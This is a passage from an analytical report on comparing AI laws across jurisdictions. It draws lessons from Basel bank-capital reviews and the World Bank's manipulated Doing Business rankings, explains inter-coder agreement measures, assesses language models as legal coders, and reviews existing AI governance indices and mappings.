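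A single ratio can also hide changes in opposite directions. *Bank Regulation and Supervision Ten Years after the Global Financial Crisis* (Anginer, Bertay and colleagues, 2019) reports that average bank capital in rich OECD countries rose from 14.6 percent of risk-weighted assets in 2010 to 18.7 percent in 2016. (Risk-weighting counts a risky loan for more than a safe one.) Meanwhile, more countries let banks count certain kinds of debt, and gains from revaluing assets, as highest-quality capital. Suppose a bank has €10 of owners' money against €100 of risk-weighted assets. If its regulator lets it also count €3 of debt as capital, its ratio rises from 10 to 13 percent without the owners putting in any more money.

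### Grading countries against an agreed standard

The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, sets international standards for bank capital. The standards are binding only once members write them into their own law, so the Committee reviews whether members have done so. Its *RCAP Jurisdictional assessments* (2025) covers 28 jurisdictions that hold 90 percent of the world's banking assets.

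The reviewers compare a jurisdiction's rules with the standard, talk to its officials and some of its banks, and judge how much any differences matter. They then grade each part of the rules as compliant, largely compliant, materially non-compliant or non-compliant, and give an overall grade on the same scale.

The Basel Committee's *Assessment of Basel capital regulations in the European Union* (December 2014) gave the EU an overall grade of "materially non-compliant". Of the 14 parts assessed, eight were compliant and four largely compliant. One was materially non-compliant, mainly because of how the EU treated loans to companies and governments when banks used their own risk models. The last was non-compliant because the EU exempted certain derivatives from a capital charge that covers losses when the other party to a contract becomes less creditworthy.

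Averaging the grades would have given the EU a different overall result. If the four grades were worth 3, 2, 1 and 0 points, the EU would have averaged 2.4, which is closest to "largely compliant", the grade the United States got on the same day. But the Committee's method gives the lower grade when a jurisdiction has not met key provisions, so the EU's eight good grades could not make up for a serious gap.

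Bruegel's *The European Union is the global laggard on Basel III* notes that every other jurisdiction reviewed by then, including China, was graded "compliant". The reviews do not assess how supervisors apply the rules or whether banks hold enough capital, so the grades don't show that Chinese banks were safer than European ones. Countries also don't get a better grade for going beyond the minimum, so two compliant countries can differ considerably in strictness.

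A similar review of AI laws would need a text that governments had agreed on, and none exists for frontier models. A researcher could grade every country's laws against the EU's Code of Practice, but the grades would measure similarity to the EU's approach rather than strictness.

### The same portfolio with three times the capital

Identical rules can have different effects if they let companies make their own calculations. The Basel standards let large banks use internal models to work out how much capital they needed for the shares, bonds and other assets they traded. To see how much this mattered, the Basel Committee gave 17 banks from nine countries the same imaginary portfolios in June 2013. The banks' answers differed, and supervisors visited six of the banks to find out why.

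According to the Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2013), the capital required for the broadest portfolio ranged from €6.3 million at one bank to €19.7 million at another. For a portfolio of simpler assets, the range was €8.6 million to €18.5 million. The standard deviation was about a quarter of the average in both cases.

Much of the calculation depends on *value at risk*, an estimate of the loss a bank should exceed only 1 percent of the time. Suppose two banks hold the same shares. One uses prices from the past year, which was calm, and estimates this loss at €1 million. The other also includes an earlier, more turbulent year and gets €1.6 million. If both supervisors require capital of three times the estimate, the first bank needs €3 million and the second €4.8 million. The length of the price history was one of the main reasons for the differences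 the Committee found.

The multipliers that supervisors set mattered much less. For value at risk, they ranged from 3 to 4.2. When the Committee recalculated the results with every multiplier at 3, the range for the broadest portfolio did not change. A comparison of the multipliers alone would therefore have missed most of the variation. Supervisors may still have contributed to the variation when they approved the banks' models, because some may accept choices that others would reject.

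The Basel Committee's *Regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets in the banking book* (2013) describes a similar exercise on loans with 32 banks. The banks mostly agreed on which borrowers were riskier, but not on how risky they were. For a few outliers, these differences could lower a reported capital ratio of 10 percent to 8 or raise it to 12. Most of the variation in banks' actual figures came from their holding different assets, so a fair comparison needed imaginary portfolios.

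Imaginary cases also have limits, because they can make a rule look less important than it is in practice. One part of the 2013 exercise covered complex credit products and a rule that set a minimum charge. The minimum applied in only four of 68 test results, yet four of the ten banks involved said that it applied to their real holdings.

### Doing Business and its manipulated scores

The World Bank's *Doing Business* reports used imaginary cases to compare ordinary business regulation in up to 190 economies. One was the truck deal for measuring shareholder protection. Another was a new company with five local owners, between ten and fifty employees, and starting capital of ten times the country's average income per person. Local lawyers and other experts listed every step needed to register the company, with its time and cost. Other cases covered building a warehouse, connecting it to the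 electricity grid and suing over an unpaid bill.

Fixed facts made the answers comparable but the cases narrow. The company was in the country's largest business city, or in one of the two largest for a few very populous countries, so China could improve its score without changing anything outside Beijing and Shanghai. The cases also assumed that the company knew and followed the rules, though many small firms do not.

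The Bank combined the scores into a ranking that governments watched closely. It paused the reports in 2020 after complaints from whistleblowers, and the next year it hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. Devex's *World Bank scraps Doing Business rankings due to data irregularities* says that the lawyers reviewed some 80,000 documents. They found that the office of the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, had pressed staff to change the method to raise China's score in the 2018 report. They also said that Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, had applied pressure. Georgieva, who by then led the International Monetary Fund, rejected the findings about her role, and the Fund's board kept her in her post.

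China had ranked 78th in the 2018 report, but the Bank's own review put its correct position at 85th. The 2020 report had irregularities in the data for Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Azerbaijan, according to Norvan Reports' *World Bank Group to discontinue ‘Doing Business’ report*. The corrections moved Azerbaijan up from 34th to 28th, so the irregularities had not always favoured the country concerned. LSE's *World Bank business rankings* reports that the investigation strongly criticised Simeon Djankov, a founder of the project, over the 2020 data. The World Bank (2021) ended the reports on the day it published the findings.

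Governments can raise a score without falsifying anything, by changing the rules it measures. China's bank regulator did this in response to a Basel review, as China's highest court did after the bad result on the truck deal. beSpacific's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP) Assessment of Basel III regulations* (2013) reports that the regulator issued new notices six months into the review, partly because of the review, and that these brought its rules closer to the standard. The Basel reviews check only whether the text of the rules matches the standard, so changing the text is the intended result. The *Doing Business* score was supposed to reflect how easy it was to run a business, but a government could improve the answers to the questions while leaving that almost unchanged.

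A grade doesn't always have this effect. The EU kept its derivatives exemption when it revised its capital rules in 2024, a decade after the Committee marked that part of the rules non-compliant.

Banks also adjust their activities to suit what a regulator measures. Under the Basel framework, the world's most important banks are expected to hold extra capital according to a score for size, complexity and similar features. A bank can lower its score by cutting back some activities just before the reporting date and resuming them afterwards. In October, the Basel Committee (2026) published final amendments to curb this "window dressing". AI developers could do something similar if a law counted only the compute used in a particular period or the models on sale on a particular date.

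The World Bank replaced *Doing Business* with Business Ready (B-READY), which first appeared in 2024 and covered 50 economies. It scores each topic on three pillars: the regulatory framework (the rules), public services (the institutions and systems that help companies comply), and operational efficiency (how things work for companies in practice). A country might, for example, have good rules on electricity connections and an efficient website for applications, while companies still wait months for power. *Doing Business* often combined rules and practice in a single score, whereas B-READY's separate scores show where the problem is. B-READY also publishes no single overall ranking, which gives governments a less obvious target.

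B-READY consults experts and also surveys ordinary companies for some of its information on practice. Such surveys would be hard to run for frontier AI because a country may have only two or three frontier developers, too few for reliable statistics or anonymous answers.

### Running the same AI case through every law

Researchers could compare AI laws by giving lawyers in every jurisdiction the same facts about a model or an incident. The lawyers would list what the company must do, by when and for which authority, and cite the provision that requires it. They would also say what the authority could do if the company refused, but they would not rate the law's strictness. At least two lawyers in each jurisdiction should answer separately, so that researchers can distinguish differences between laws from disagreements between lawyers.

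One case could involve a company whose own tests suggest that its new model could help a novice make a dangerous pathogen. The lawyers would say whether the company could still release it. In California, that would depend on the company's own safety framework.

The researchers should then change one fact at a time, such as the amount of compute, the company's revenue or whether the model is used only internally, to find where each duty begins. They would also need a varied set of cases, since the Basel exercise shows that a few examples can make an important rule look irrelevant.

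A second exercise would follow the Basel portfolios more closely by keeping the law the same and changing the company. Researchers could show the pathogen results to five developers and ask each whether its published framework would allow the release. The answers would show how much the strictness of California's law varies between companies. Developers might give answers that made them look careful, so the researchers should ask which passage of the framework each answer is based on and have someone outside the company check the answer against it.

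If governments came to care about the results, some would write rules to fit the cases. Researchers could make this harder by using new cases in each round and keeping them secret until the lawyers had answered. They should also publish every answer with its legal source and a record of who changed it and why, so that outsiders could spot the kind of alteration that ended *Doing Business*.

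## How far do coders agree when they read the same law?

Two lawyers separately coding the same AI law will sometimes answer the same question differently. Researchers need to know how often this happens before they compare jurisdictions. If coders often differ by a point when they score California, a one-point gap between California and South Korea is weak evidence that one is stricter than the other.

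### Four measures of agreement

Percentage agreement is the share of cases in which two coders give the same value. It is easy to understand but does not account for chance. Two coders who each answered "no" to a random 90 percent of questions, without reading the law, would still agree about 82 percent of the time. The other three measures in the table correct for this, with 1 meaning perfect agreement and 0 meaning the agreement expected by chance.

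| Measure | Formula | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage agreement | Pₒ = matching cases ÷ all cases | As a first look, alongside another measure |
| Cohen's kappa | κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) ÷ (1 − Pₑ) | Two coders, values with no order (such as yes and no) |
| Weighted kappa | κ = 1 − Σ(wᵢⱼ × oᵢⱼ) ÷ Σ(wᵢⱼ × eᵢⱼ) | Two coders, an ordered scale (such as 1 to 5) |
| Krippendorff's alpha | α = 1 − Dₒ ÷ Dₑ | Any number of coders, missing values, ordered or unordered scales |

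Pₑ is the agreement that chance alone would produce. For kappa, it is the product of the two coders' rates of using each value, summed over all values.

Weighted kappa treats a large disagreement as worse than a small one. In the formula, oᵢⱼ is the share of cases that the first coder scores i and the second scores j, eᵢⱼ is the share expected by chance, and wᵢⱼ is the weight on that disagreement. Linear weights equal the distance between the two scores, and quadratic weights equal its square. A disagreement between 1 and 5 therefore counts 4 times as much as one between 4 and 5 under linear weights, and 16 times as much under quadratic weights. Prabhakar and colleagues want researchers to declare which they use. Both kinds of weights treat every step on the scale as equal, which is doubtful for law, where the step from a voluntary practice to a binding duty may matter more than any other.

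The choice between plain and quadratic kappa doesn't always change the result much. In *Evidence-Grounded Auditing of Identification Assumptions in Climate-Policy Causal Evaluations* (2026), two annotators rated risks in research papers as low, medium or high. They agreed on 45 of 54 ratings and were never more than one step apart. Plain kappa was 0.56 and quadratic kappa was 0.62. The two values were probably close because most ratings were "medium", so even random disagreements would mostly have been one step.

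Krippendorff's alpha compares the observed disagreement between coders with the disagreement expected if all their values were pooled and paired at random. It suits large projects in which different people code different items. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) used it because sixteen volunteers, in changing pairs, had scored evaluation reports by AI developers and outsiders on an ordered scale. Alpha was 0.75 for reports published when a model came out and 0.83 for later ones.

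### When a duty is rare

Suppose two coders read 100 provisions and decide whether each one creates a binding duty on model developers.

| | Coder B: yes | Coder B: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: yes | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Coder A: no | 5 | 85 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The two coders agree on 90 of the 100 provisions, so observed agreement (Pₒ) is 0.90. Each coder says "yes" 10 percent of the time, so chance agreement is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.44. For alpha, the coders' 200 answers are pooled. They include 20 yeses and 180 noes, so two answers drawn at random differ with probability 2 × 20 × 180 ÷ (200 × 199) = 0.181. The coders disagree on 10 percent of provisions, so alpha is 1 − 0.10 ÷ 0.181 = 0.45.

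The 90 percent agreement is less impressive than it sounds because most of it concerns provisions, such as definitions and funding clauses, that hardly anyone would mistake for a duty on developers. Each coder found ten duties, but only five are on both lists. If the coders had agreed on 45 yeses and 45 noes instead, the same 90 percent would have given a kappa of 0.80.

Real data show the same pattern. For *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), people recoded texts from earlier studies. In four of these studies, fewer than 14 percent of the labels were positive, and raw agreement was above 85 percent while alpha was below 0.45. According to the paper, changing one label in a set of 100 texts can also shift alpha dramatically. In the example above, if coder B changed one answer so that the lists shared six duties, kappa would rise from 0.44 to 0.52. A rough 95 percent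 confidence interval around 0.44 runs from 0.1 to 0.8.

Some statisticians think kappa is too low when a category is rare. An alternative, Gwet's AC1, estimates chance agreement on a yes/no question as 2 × p × (1 − p), where p is the average share of yeses. Here that gives 0.18, so AC1 is (0.90 − 0.18) ÷ 0.82 = 0.88, while kappa for the same hundred provisions is 0.44. For a study of developers' duties, kappa is the more useful warning, because readers will mainly use the yeses. Publishing the four counts in the table would let readers calculate either measure.

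This makes fixed cut-offs hard to defend. Under Krippendorff's customary cut-offs, scores of 0.80 and above are reliable, 0.67 to 0.79 are tentative and anything lower is unreliable. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (2026) applied these cut-offs to 46 language models. *Providing More Efficient Access To Government Records* (2020) is more generous, describing a kappa of 0.67 as "substantial agreement", although that is the lowest score that counts as tentative under Krippendorff's cut-offs.

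A cut-off also doesn't account for how many values the coders could choose from. In *Can AI agents make law?* (2026), two people sorted 100 constitution-like clauses into themes. They agreed on only 64 percent of the clauses, but kappa was 0.60 because chance agreement was low with so many possible labels. A cut-off doesn't account for how the scores will be used, either. An error rate that barely affects an average over 100 countries could easily reverse a comparison between California and New York.

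### What AGORA reports

Few projects that code AI law publish figures on how well their coders agree. One exception is AGORA, an archive of AI laws, standards and policies hosted by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Arnold, Schiff and colleagues explain in *Introducing the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA)* that an annotator reads each document and decides which of 77 tags apply. A second person then reviews the tags, and the two discuss any disagreements.

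To test this process, two separate pairs of coders tagged the same 21 documents. Arnold and colleagues report average agreement of 91.4 on Guilford's g and 0.83 on AC1, which ranged from 0.43 to 1 across the tags. They don't report kappa or alpha.

The first two figures appear to be mislabelled. For a yes/no tag, Guilford's g is twice the percentage agreement minus one, and AC1 can't be lower than g, but the reported AC1 is. The numbers are consistent if 91.4 is the percentage agreement and 0.83 is Guilford's g, because 2 × 0.914 − 1 = 0.83. The lowest values fit the same pattern, since 71.4 percent is 15 documents out of 21, and 2 × 0.714 − 1 = 0.43.

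Annotators applied about 10 of the 77 tags to the average document. If the test documents were typical, 91 percent agreement would correspond to a kappa of roughly 0.6, pooled across all tags. That is respectable for legal text, but anyone using a single tag needs the figure for that tag. A single screener also decided which documents entered the archive, and the test didn't cover those decisions.

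### Why coders disagree

Some disagreements come from vague terms in the law or the codebook, as with the word "allows" in the shareholder index that Spamann corrected. Clearer instructions can help. In *Runtime Verification of Multiple Natural Language Criteria for Agent Governance* (2026), three annotators judged 75 items under EU rules on AI transparency and data protection and a US rule for brokers. When they relabelled 35 contested items using instructions that spelled out what triggers each rule and what it requires, kappa between pairs of annotators was 0.73 to 0.91. They had already seen these items, so new ones would have been a tougher test.

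Coding instructions can't settle a question that the law leaves open. The attorneys in *Providing More Efficient Access To Government Records* marked paragraphs of US government documents that a legal privilege might protect from release. They disagreed on 75 of 447 paragraphs, and 69 of those disagreements went in the same direction. Many involved officials' "talking points", whose status the courts hadn't settled. A coder who finds such a question in an AI law should record that lawyers disagree, because picking one answer would make the law look clearer than it is.

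Cross-references cause a different kind of error. One section may impose a duty on a "large frontier developer", another may define that term, and a third may set the penalty. A coder who reads only the first can't tell whom the duty binds. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation* explains that AGORA now tags most documents in short segments, without considering cross-references or definitions elsewhere in the document. Tagging this way probably makes agreement easier, but a researcher who wants to know what a company must do has to put the segments back together.

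Many laws also leave details to later rules. Two coders could disagree about whom South Korea's Act covers because only one had read the decree that sets its compute threshold.

Translation can also cause disagreement. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so one translator may write "safety assessment" where another writes "security assessment". Coders who read different translations could then disagree about whether China requires safety assessments, even though both translations are correct. Prabhakar and colleagues add that a term can have different practical effects in two legal systems even when the translations look alike.

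Sometimes two legal instruments together create one duty. The EU AI Act requires incident reports but sets no fixed deadline, while its Code of Practice sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days. One coder might record no fixed deadline, another might record 2 to 15 days, and a third might record two separate reporting duties. Coders need to agree on what counts as one duty before anyone calculates kappa, because the formula compares their answers about the same items.

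### Language models as coders

Researchers increasingly use language models as coders because a model can read every AI law in a day. The most relevant test of their accuracy covers American unemployment insurance law. Each year, attorneys at the US Department of Labor spend more than six months compiling tables of state law, which Hariri and Ho turned into a set of test questions in an earlier study. In *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026) tested three AI research tools on 1,647 yes/no questions from that set. Westlaw AI got 58 percent right, Lexis+ AI 64 percent, and STARA, which some of the team had helped to build, 83 percent. Answering "yes" every time would have scored 50 percent.

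The team then checked the 181 cases in which STARA had found a provision that the attorneys' tables didn't list. STARA was right in 135 of them, which raised its accuracy to 92 percent. The attorneys had missed rules with unusual wording and rules hidden in definitions or cross-references. But 92 percent may be too high, because the team mostly rechecked cases in which STARA and the attorneys disagreed. If both had missed a provision, STARA's answer still counted as correct.

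Many of the mistakes would be easy to repeat with AI law. Westlaw's tool treated laws on deducting child support from benefits as permission to deduct food stamp debts. STARA reported a Michigan formula that applied only to claims from before October 2000, because the question left open whether expired rules count. It also missed rules that Utah, Oregon and Nevada put in regulations or policy documents, because it searched only statutes.

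The wording or scope of a request can change an AI tool's answers. When Afane and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI about three states at a time instead of all fifty, 12 of its 24 answers changed, and its accuracy on those questions rose from 66 to 83 percent. Models can also favour one label. *Assessing the Reliability of Large Language Models for Deductive Qualitative Coding* (2025) found that ChatGPT models overused the category "Law and Crime" when sorting summaries of legal cases. The researchers had to tell the models to choose it only when no other category clearly applied.

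Some studies find that a model agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other. In *Unmitigated?* (2026), coders decided whether passages from company documents acknowledged an AI risk. Kappa was 0.64 to 0.88 between the model and a human, and 0.43 to 0.72 between humans. This is encouraging, but low agreement between people sets a low bar for the model. In the test with clearer instructions for contested items, the three annotators agreed much better with one another than with Claude Sonnet 4.6 (0.57 to 0.61), which had worked from the same conditions.

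Taking the majority answer from several models is a poor way to catch mistakes if the models make the same ones. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested this with multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. A vote among 15 models scored 84 percent, while the best single model scored 91 percent. At least one model was right on 98 percent of the questions, but voting did not reliably select the correct answer.

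Language models also share errors outside law. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models on two large sets of test results. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 42 percent of the time in one set and 60 percent in the other, around twice what chance would produce. More accurate models had more errors in common, so using better models won't necessarily make voting safer. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found, in a small test on 46 science questions, that models from OpenAI and Anthropic sometimes gave the same wrong answer, both with high confidence. Agreement among three models on a score is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three lawyers who worked separately.

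Large projects already rely on language models to classify documents. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* describes a test that compared five models with six human reviewers on six documents. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then classified more than 950 documents. Six documents are too few to show how well a model handles laws from many legal systems. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which leads the project, warns that the model sometimes marks documents as covering risks that they don't cover. In a study of strictness, this error would tend to inflate the scores of long laws that mention many subjects.

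Most of these tests used older models, and newer ones probably make fewer mistakes. Researchers should still test the model they plan to use on the laws they plan to code, including some in languages other than English.

### High agreement on a wrong answer

Westlaw's tool gave the same answer, "yes", both times to all 24 questions on which Lexis+ AI changed half its answers. Seven of Westlaw's 24 answers were wrong.

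People can also be consistently wrong if they share a faulty definition. AGORA's "evaluation" tag applies to text that requires *or encourages* the evaluation of AI systems. Two careful annotators could apply this tag correctly and agree every time, but if a researcher used it to count binding testing duties, a voluntary guideline would count as much as a statute.

A better check is to compare the scores with what the law requires companies to do. Suppose two countries get the same score for evaluation, but local lawyers say that only one of them requires developers to test a model before release. Unless the lawyers are wrong, the scoring rule is too coarse, however well the coders agree.

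### A sound coding procedure

Before anyone assigns a score, researchers should fix the list of statutes, decrees and codes they will use, recording each one's date, legal status and language. They should also decide how to treat expired rules and laws that haven't taken effect. Otherwise, one coder working in December 2026 might include New York's RAISE Act while another leaves it out because its duties don't begin until January.

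Researchers should then divide the texts into units and try the codebook on a few laws outside the study. If binding duties are rare, a random sample of provisions may contain too few for a useful agreement figure. The test sample should therefore include extra provisions that look like duties, plus a random selection of the rest to catch duties in unexpected places. Agreement figures from this sample won't apply to the whole body of law, so the researchers should explain how they chose the sample.

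At least two people should independently score every item and cite the text behind each score. A language model can be an extra reader, especially for finding provisions that people missed, but a person should check every passage it cites.

The researchers should calculate agreement for each item before the coders discuss their answers. After a discussion, high agreement may only mean that one coder was more persuasive or more senior. The coders can then settle their differences for the final dataset. Prabhakar and colleagues recommend keeping the original scores, because they show which parts of the codebook need work.

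In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) went further by registering the coding instrument and the rules for resolving disagreements before applying those rules to the full set of documents, and by recording a reason for every contested value. Perez also audited a sample of cases on which the coders had agreed and corrected some of them. Few projects audit agreed cases, although this is the only one of these steps that could catch an error both coders had made.

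Lawyers from each jurisdiction should review the results, including a sample of undisputed ones. They should answer the legal question before they see the coders' score. If their answers lead to a change in the codebook, the coders should apply the new rule to every jurisdiction, not only the one where the problem appeared.

Coders also need a way to record that they don't know. In the framework by Prabhakar and colleagues, the lowest score means that a defined search found no relevant provision. If the search can't settle the matter, perhaps because a decree is unpublished or no reliable translation exists, the coder marks the item "not scorable".

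Automated searches make it more important to distinguish information that wasn't found from provisions that don't exist. *Navigating Global AI Regulation* (Ford, Rane and Leavy, 2026) presents a system that answers questions from 242 policy documents. Asked to compare Egypt's and India's national AI strategies, the system retrieved a detailed account of Egypt's but only brief mentions of India's, and reported that it lacked the information for a full comparison. A coder who entered India's missing details as zeros would have recorded a failed search as a finding about Indian policy.

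Coders may disagree about whether an item is scorable at all. Krippendorff's alpha can skip missing values, so entering "not scorable" as missing would drop every case in which one coder found a provision and the other couldn't tell. Researchers should first calculate agreement on which items are scorable, then agreement on the scores.

Leaving out unscorable items can also make the laws of a country that publishes little look stricter than they are. Suppose a country scores 4 out of 5 on two items and the third can't be scored, so the country's average is 4. If a later search confirms that the third provision doesn't exist, that item scores 1 and the average falls to 3. The first average should always appear with a note that it covers only two of the three items.

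## What do current AI governance indices and mappings measure?

Several projects publish counts, scores or maps of AI governance. Few set out to measure stringency, so researchers using their data have to check what the numbers represent.

### Counts and country rankings

Stanford University's annual AI Index counts the AI-related bills that legislatures pass. Schwab and colleagues note that it covers only the G20, a group of large economies, and so includes only eleven of the twenty jurisdictions they mapped. The count can show whether lawmakers are paying more attention to AI, but it is a poor measure of strictness, because the EU AI Act and a short act that sets up an advisory committee each count as one. Splitting one law into three would add two to the count without making the rules any stricter. The count also leaves out rules issued by regulators, such as China's Interim Measures on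 generative AI.

The OECD's AI Policy Navigator, an inventory with profiles of 89 states, is a good place to start looking for laws, and Schwab and colleagues began their search there. But they found that such inventories often list a country's instruments without recording which duties those instruments impose, or on whom.

Prabhakar and colleagues describe three larger projects that score countries on many features at once. The 2026 Global Index on Responsible AI covers 135 jurisdictions with 38 indicators and 68,138 data points, about thirteen per indicator in each jurisdiction. It includes evidence on implementation and on whether civil society takes part. The AGILE Index scores 40 countries on 43 indicators, grouped into 17 dimensions and four pillars. The 2025 Government AI Readiness Index covers 195 governments and measures whether they can use AI for public benefit, so a strong technology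 sector and good data raise a country's score.

A country's score on the Global Index could rise if its campaigners became more active, even without any new legal duty. This makes sense for an index of responsible AI, but it makes the total unsuitable for measuring how strict the country's law is. Indicators that deal only with law may be usable if the researcher checks how each one treats guidance and bills.

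### A scale with a moving top

In *AI Regulation Map*, Ria describes a website that scores AI governance in 196 countries. Ria is a software engineer in Chile with no background in policy. Anthropic's language model Claude does the research and assigns the scores on the first of each month.

Each country gets a score from 1 to 5 on each of five dimensions, and each score is the mean of four sub-scores. *Regulation status* runs from no engagement to comprehensive binding law. *Policy lever* is the range of instruments a government uses, and *enforcement level* runs from rules that exist only on paper to routine audits and published penalties. The country's "maturity index" is the average of these three scores. Ria leaves the other two out of the index, how centralised authority is and who takes part in making policy, because they describe how a country governs rather than how well.

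A score of 5 means the global frontier at the time of scoring, which the two or three most advanced jurisdictions set. Suppose a country scores 4 on regulation status, 3 on policy lever and 2 on enforcement, which gives it a maturity index of 3. If the EU then adopts much stricter rules, the country's regulation status score might drop to 3, and its index would fall to 2.67 even though companies there still face the same law. Ria warns users about this.

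Each month, Claude re-examines only countries whose records are old or whose scores have low confidence. After the frontier moves, a country that Claude has just re-examined could therefore score lower than one with identical laws that it has not yet re-examined. Fixed boundaries between scores, like those in the OECD's climate policy database, would prevent this.

The maturity index also gives higher scores for breadth, so a government with a single demanding statute could score lower on "policy lever" than one that combines a mild statute with grants and compliance services.

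Nobody has audited the scores, and Ria acknowledges that the model can misread or miss things, especially across languages. But the site publishes its sources, its reasoning and every monthly snapshot, so a researcher who sees a score fall can check whether a law changed before calling it deregulation. Users can also plot enforcement against regulation status, which is more informative than the average of the two.

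### Twenty jurisdictions, one provision at a time

Schwab and colleagues come much closer to measuring legal duties, because they coded individual provisions from the full texts. Their five researchers looked for provisions in four areas across 101 laws, guidelines, strategies and bills in nineteen countries and the EU, as they stood on 30 July 2026.

| Area | A provision qualifies if it... | What falls outside |
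|---|---|---|
| Systemic risk assessment | directs someone to assess serious risks to a system, a sector or society | Assessing the effect of one deployment on one person |
| Evaluation and verification | tells an identified actor to test or check something, and identifies what | A duty to audit every year that doesn't specify what the auditors examine |
| Prohibitions and monitoring | bans a use, a capability or an outcome, or requires monitoring for serious incidents | Bans in defence and national security law |
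| Serious incident reporting | creates a duty to notify someone of serious harm | Reports of near misses |

The team recorded a confirmed absence when a researcher completed the prescribed search and found nothing, and marked the area "coverage uncertain" when the search was incomplete. They could therefore report as a finding that South Africa had no relevant provision in any of the four areas.

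The dataset contains 382 provisions and 205 confirmed absences. The paper's summary table has only about 25 empty cells, so most of the absences must record that a single document lacks a provision in one area. A country that publishes many narrow documents would therefore have more absences than a country that publishes one broad document.

Their main finding is that the jurisdictions have similar forms of governance with very different legal force. Eleven of the twenty have provisions in all four areas, counting France and Germany, where EU law applies directly. But only 85 provisions, or 22 percent, are in binding law, and the EU has 26 of these and Brazil 18. Ten jurisdictions have no binding provisions of their own.

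Even the count of 85 binding provisions overstates how much law applies to AI developers. The United Kingdom has twelve, all in two statutes on online safety and crime, and none imposes a duty on the provider of a general-purpose model. Brazil's binding provisions cover crime, courts and elections. Strong wording is also not a reliable sign of legal force, since most of the 94 provisions that the team coded as requirements somebody "must" meet are not legally binding.

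Definitions follow the same pattern. Fifteen of the twenty binding instruments impose duties without defining general-purpose AI or a similar class of models, while nearly half of the guidelines, strategies and other non-binding documents include such a definition. A score for precise definitions would therefore tend to favour non-binding documents.

For catastrophic risk, the paper's most relevant result is that, according to its abstract, model developers have no binding evaluation duty outside the EU. Its detailed findings contradict this. Of the 136 evaluation provisions the paper identifies, six are in binding law, and two of those six, Article 55 of the EU Act and Article 30 of South Korea's, apply to the company that built the model. Whether the Korean article counts depends on how closely a duty must resemble a test of the model to qualify as evaluation. Until the team settles this,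 "almost none outside the EU" is a safer summary than "none".

Smaller inconsistencies affect other figures. The analysis counts a Brazilian resolution on AI in the courts as binding, but the reference list labels it soft law. The resolution probably accounts for ten provisions, and reclassifying them would lower the binding share from 22 to about 20 percent. The summary table also shows evaluation provisions for Taiwan, but the text lists it among the jurisdictions that have none.

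The paper reports no agreement statistic, so readers can't tell how common such problems are. One researcher handled each jurisdiction, and a language model helped extract about 80 percent of the records. A researcher then checked every field against the source, and outside experts reviewed the findings for each jurisdiction. These checks are useful but don't measure agreement. The codebook went through fourteen major revisions, partly in response to the coders' decisions. The team has published its lists of instruments, definitions and governing bodies but shares the coded provisions only on request, which makes independent testing harder.

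Schwab and colleagues built their framework's definitions and thresholds partly from the EU AI Act, and they warn that this partly explains the EU's complete coverage. To reduce this bias, they set a lower threshold for systemic risk than the EU does, but a country that controlled AI quite differently could still appear to regulate it less than it does. The first shareholder index had the same problem with American law.

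They also warn against treating the number of provisions as a measure of strength. They usually created one record per document section, so a duty spread over four short sections counts as four records, while the same duty in one long section counts as one.

### Strict bills in countries without frontier developers

Some of the most demanding texts in the sample are bills from Kenya, Nigeria, Brazil and Chile, none of which is in force. The bills would require AI providers to evaluate their systems and assess systemic risks. Schwab and colleagues write that they would also require incident reporting. Their own coding doesn't fully support this, because it records no reporting duty in Chile or Nigeria, and Kenya's only reporting provision is in its national strategy.

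The team also ranked the nineteen countries by national weight, which combines economic, military, technological and diplomatic measures. The four countries with strict bills rank between 12th and last. Japan, Singapore and India rank higher and rely mainly on voluntary measures for evaluating models. The researchers ask whether countries with smaller AI industries tend to regulate more ambitiously, but they don't think they can answer this with their data.

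One possible reason is that such rules place little burden on countries without frontier developers. Another is that these are drafts, and bills often lose their stricter provisions before they pass, as New York's RAISE Act did. In Chile, one expert told the team that academics, companies and civil society groups had all opposed the bill at public hearings. Two experts said that the government that took office in March 2026 had not supported it. A fair comparison would use early drafts of the New York law, rather than the negotiated version, alongside the Kenyan and Chilean bills.

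Strictly worded rules can be hard to enforce even after they pass. The mapping includes 39 absolute bans on AI uses, capabilities or outcomes, some of them in bills or guidance. Of these, 27 include no way to detect a breach, a much higher share than among conditional bans. Absolute bans are typically in criminal statutes and ethics charters, which rely on complaints or ordinary policing. Conditional bans more often come under a regulator that already supervises the companies concerned.

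### Tiers without a ranking

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assesses how well 24 countries are prepared for risks from the most capable AI. Unlike the mapping of twenty jurisdictions, it includes the United States and China. Zeng Yi of Renmin University and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge led the project, and Zeng also led work on the AGILE Index. Contributors include Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, which would be subject to rules on frontier AI.

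The researchers answered 130 yes-or-no questions about each country, grouped under 22 indicators. They then placed the country in a tier for each indicator, from S (the highest) through A, B and C to D. Each tier has its own conditions, and the researchers chose the highest tier whose conditions the country met, without adding up points.

They also decline to combine the tiers into country scores or a ranking, and instead report how many countries reach S or A, which they call "relatively stable arrangements". Sixteen of the 24 do so for setting standards, six for incident reporting, and five for controls on how companies deploy AI. The incident reporting result is consistent with Schwab and colleagues' finding that half of the jurisdictions they studied had no reporting duty of their own. Thirteen countries are in both studies, so each result partly corroborates the other, though the two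 teams used different tests.

The rules for the indicator on laws, policies and ethics show how much a tier can conceal.

| Tier | Conditions |
|---|---|
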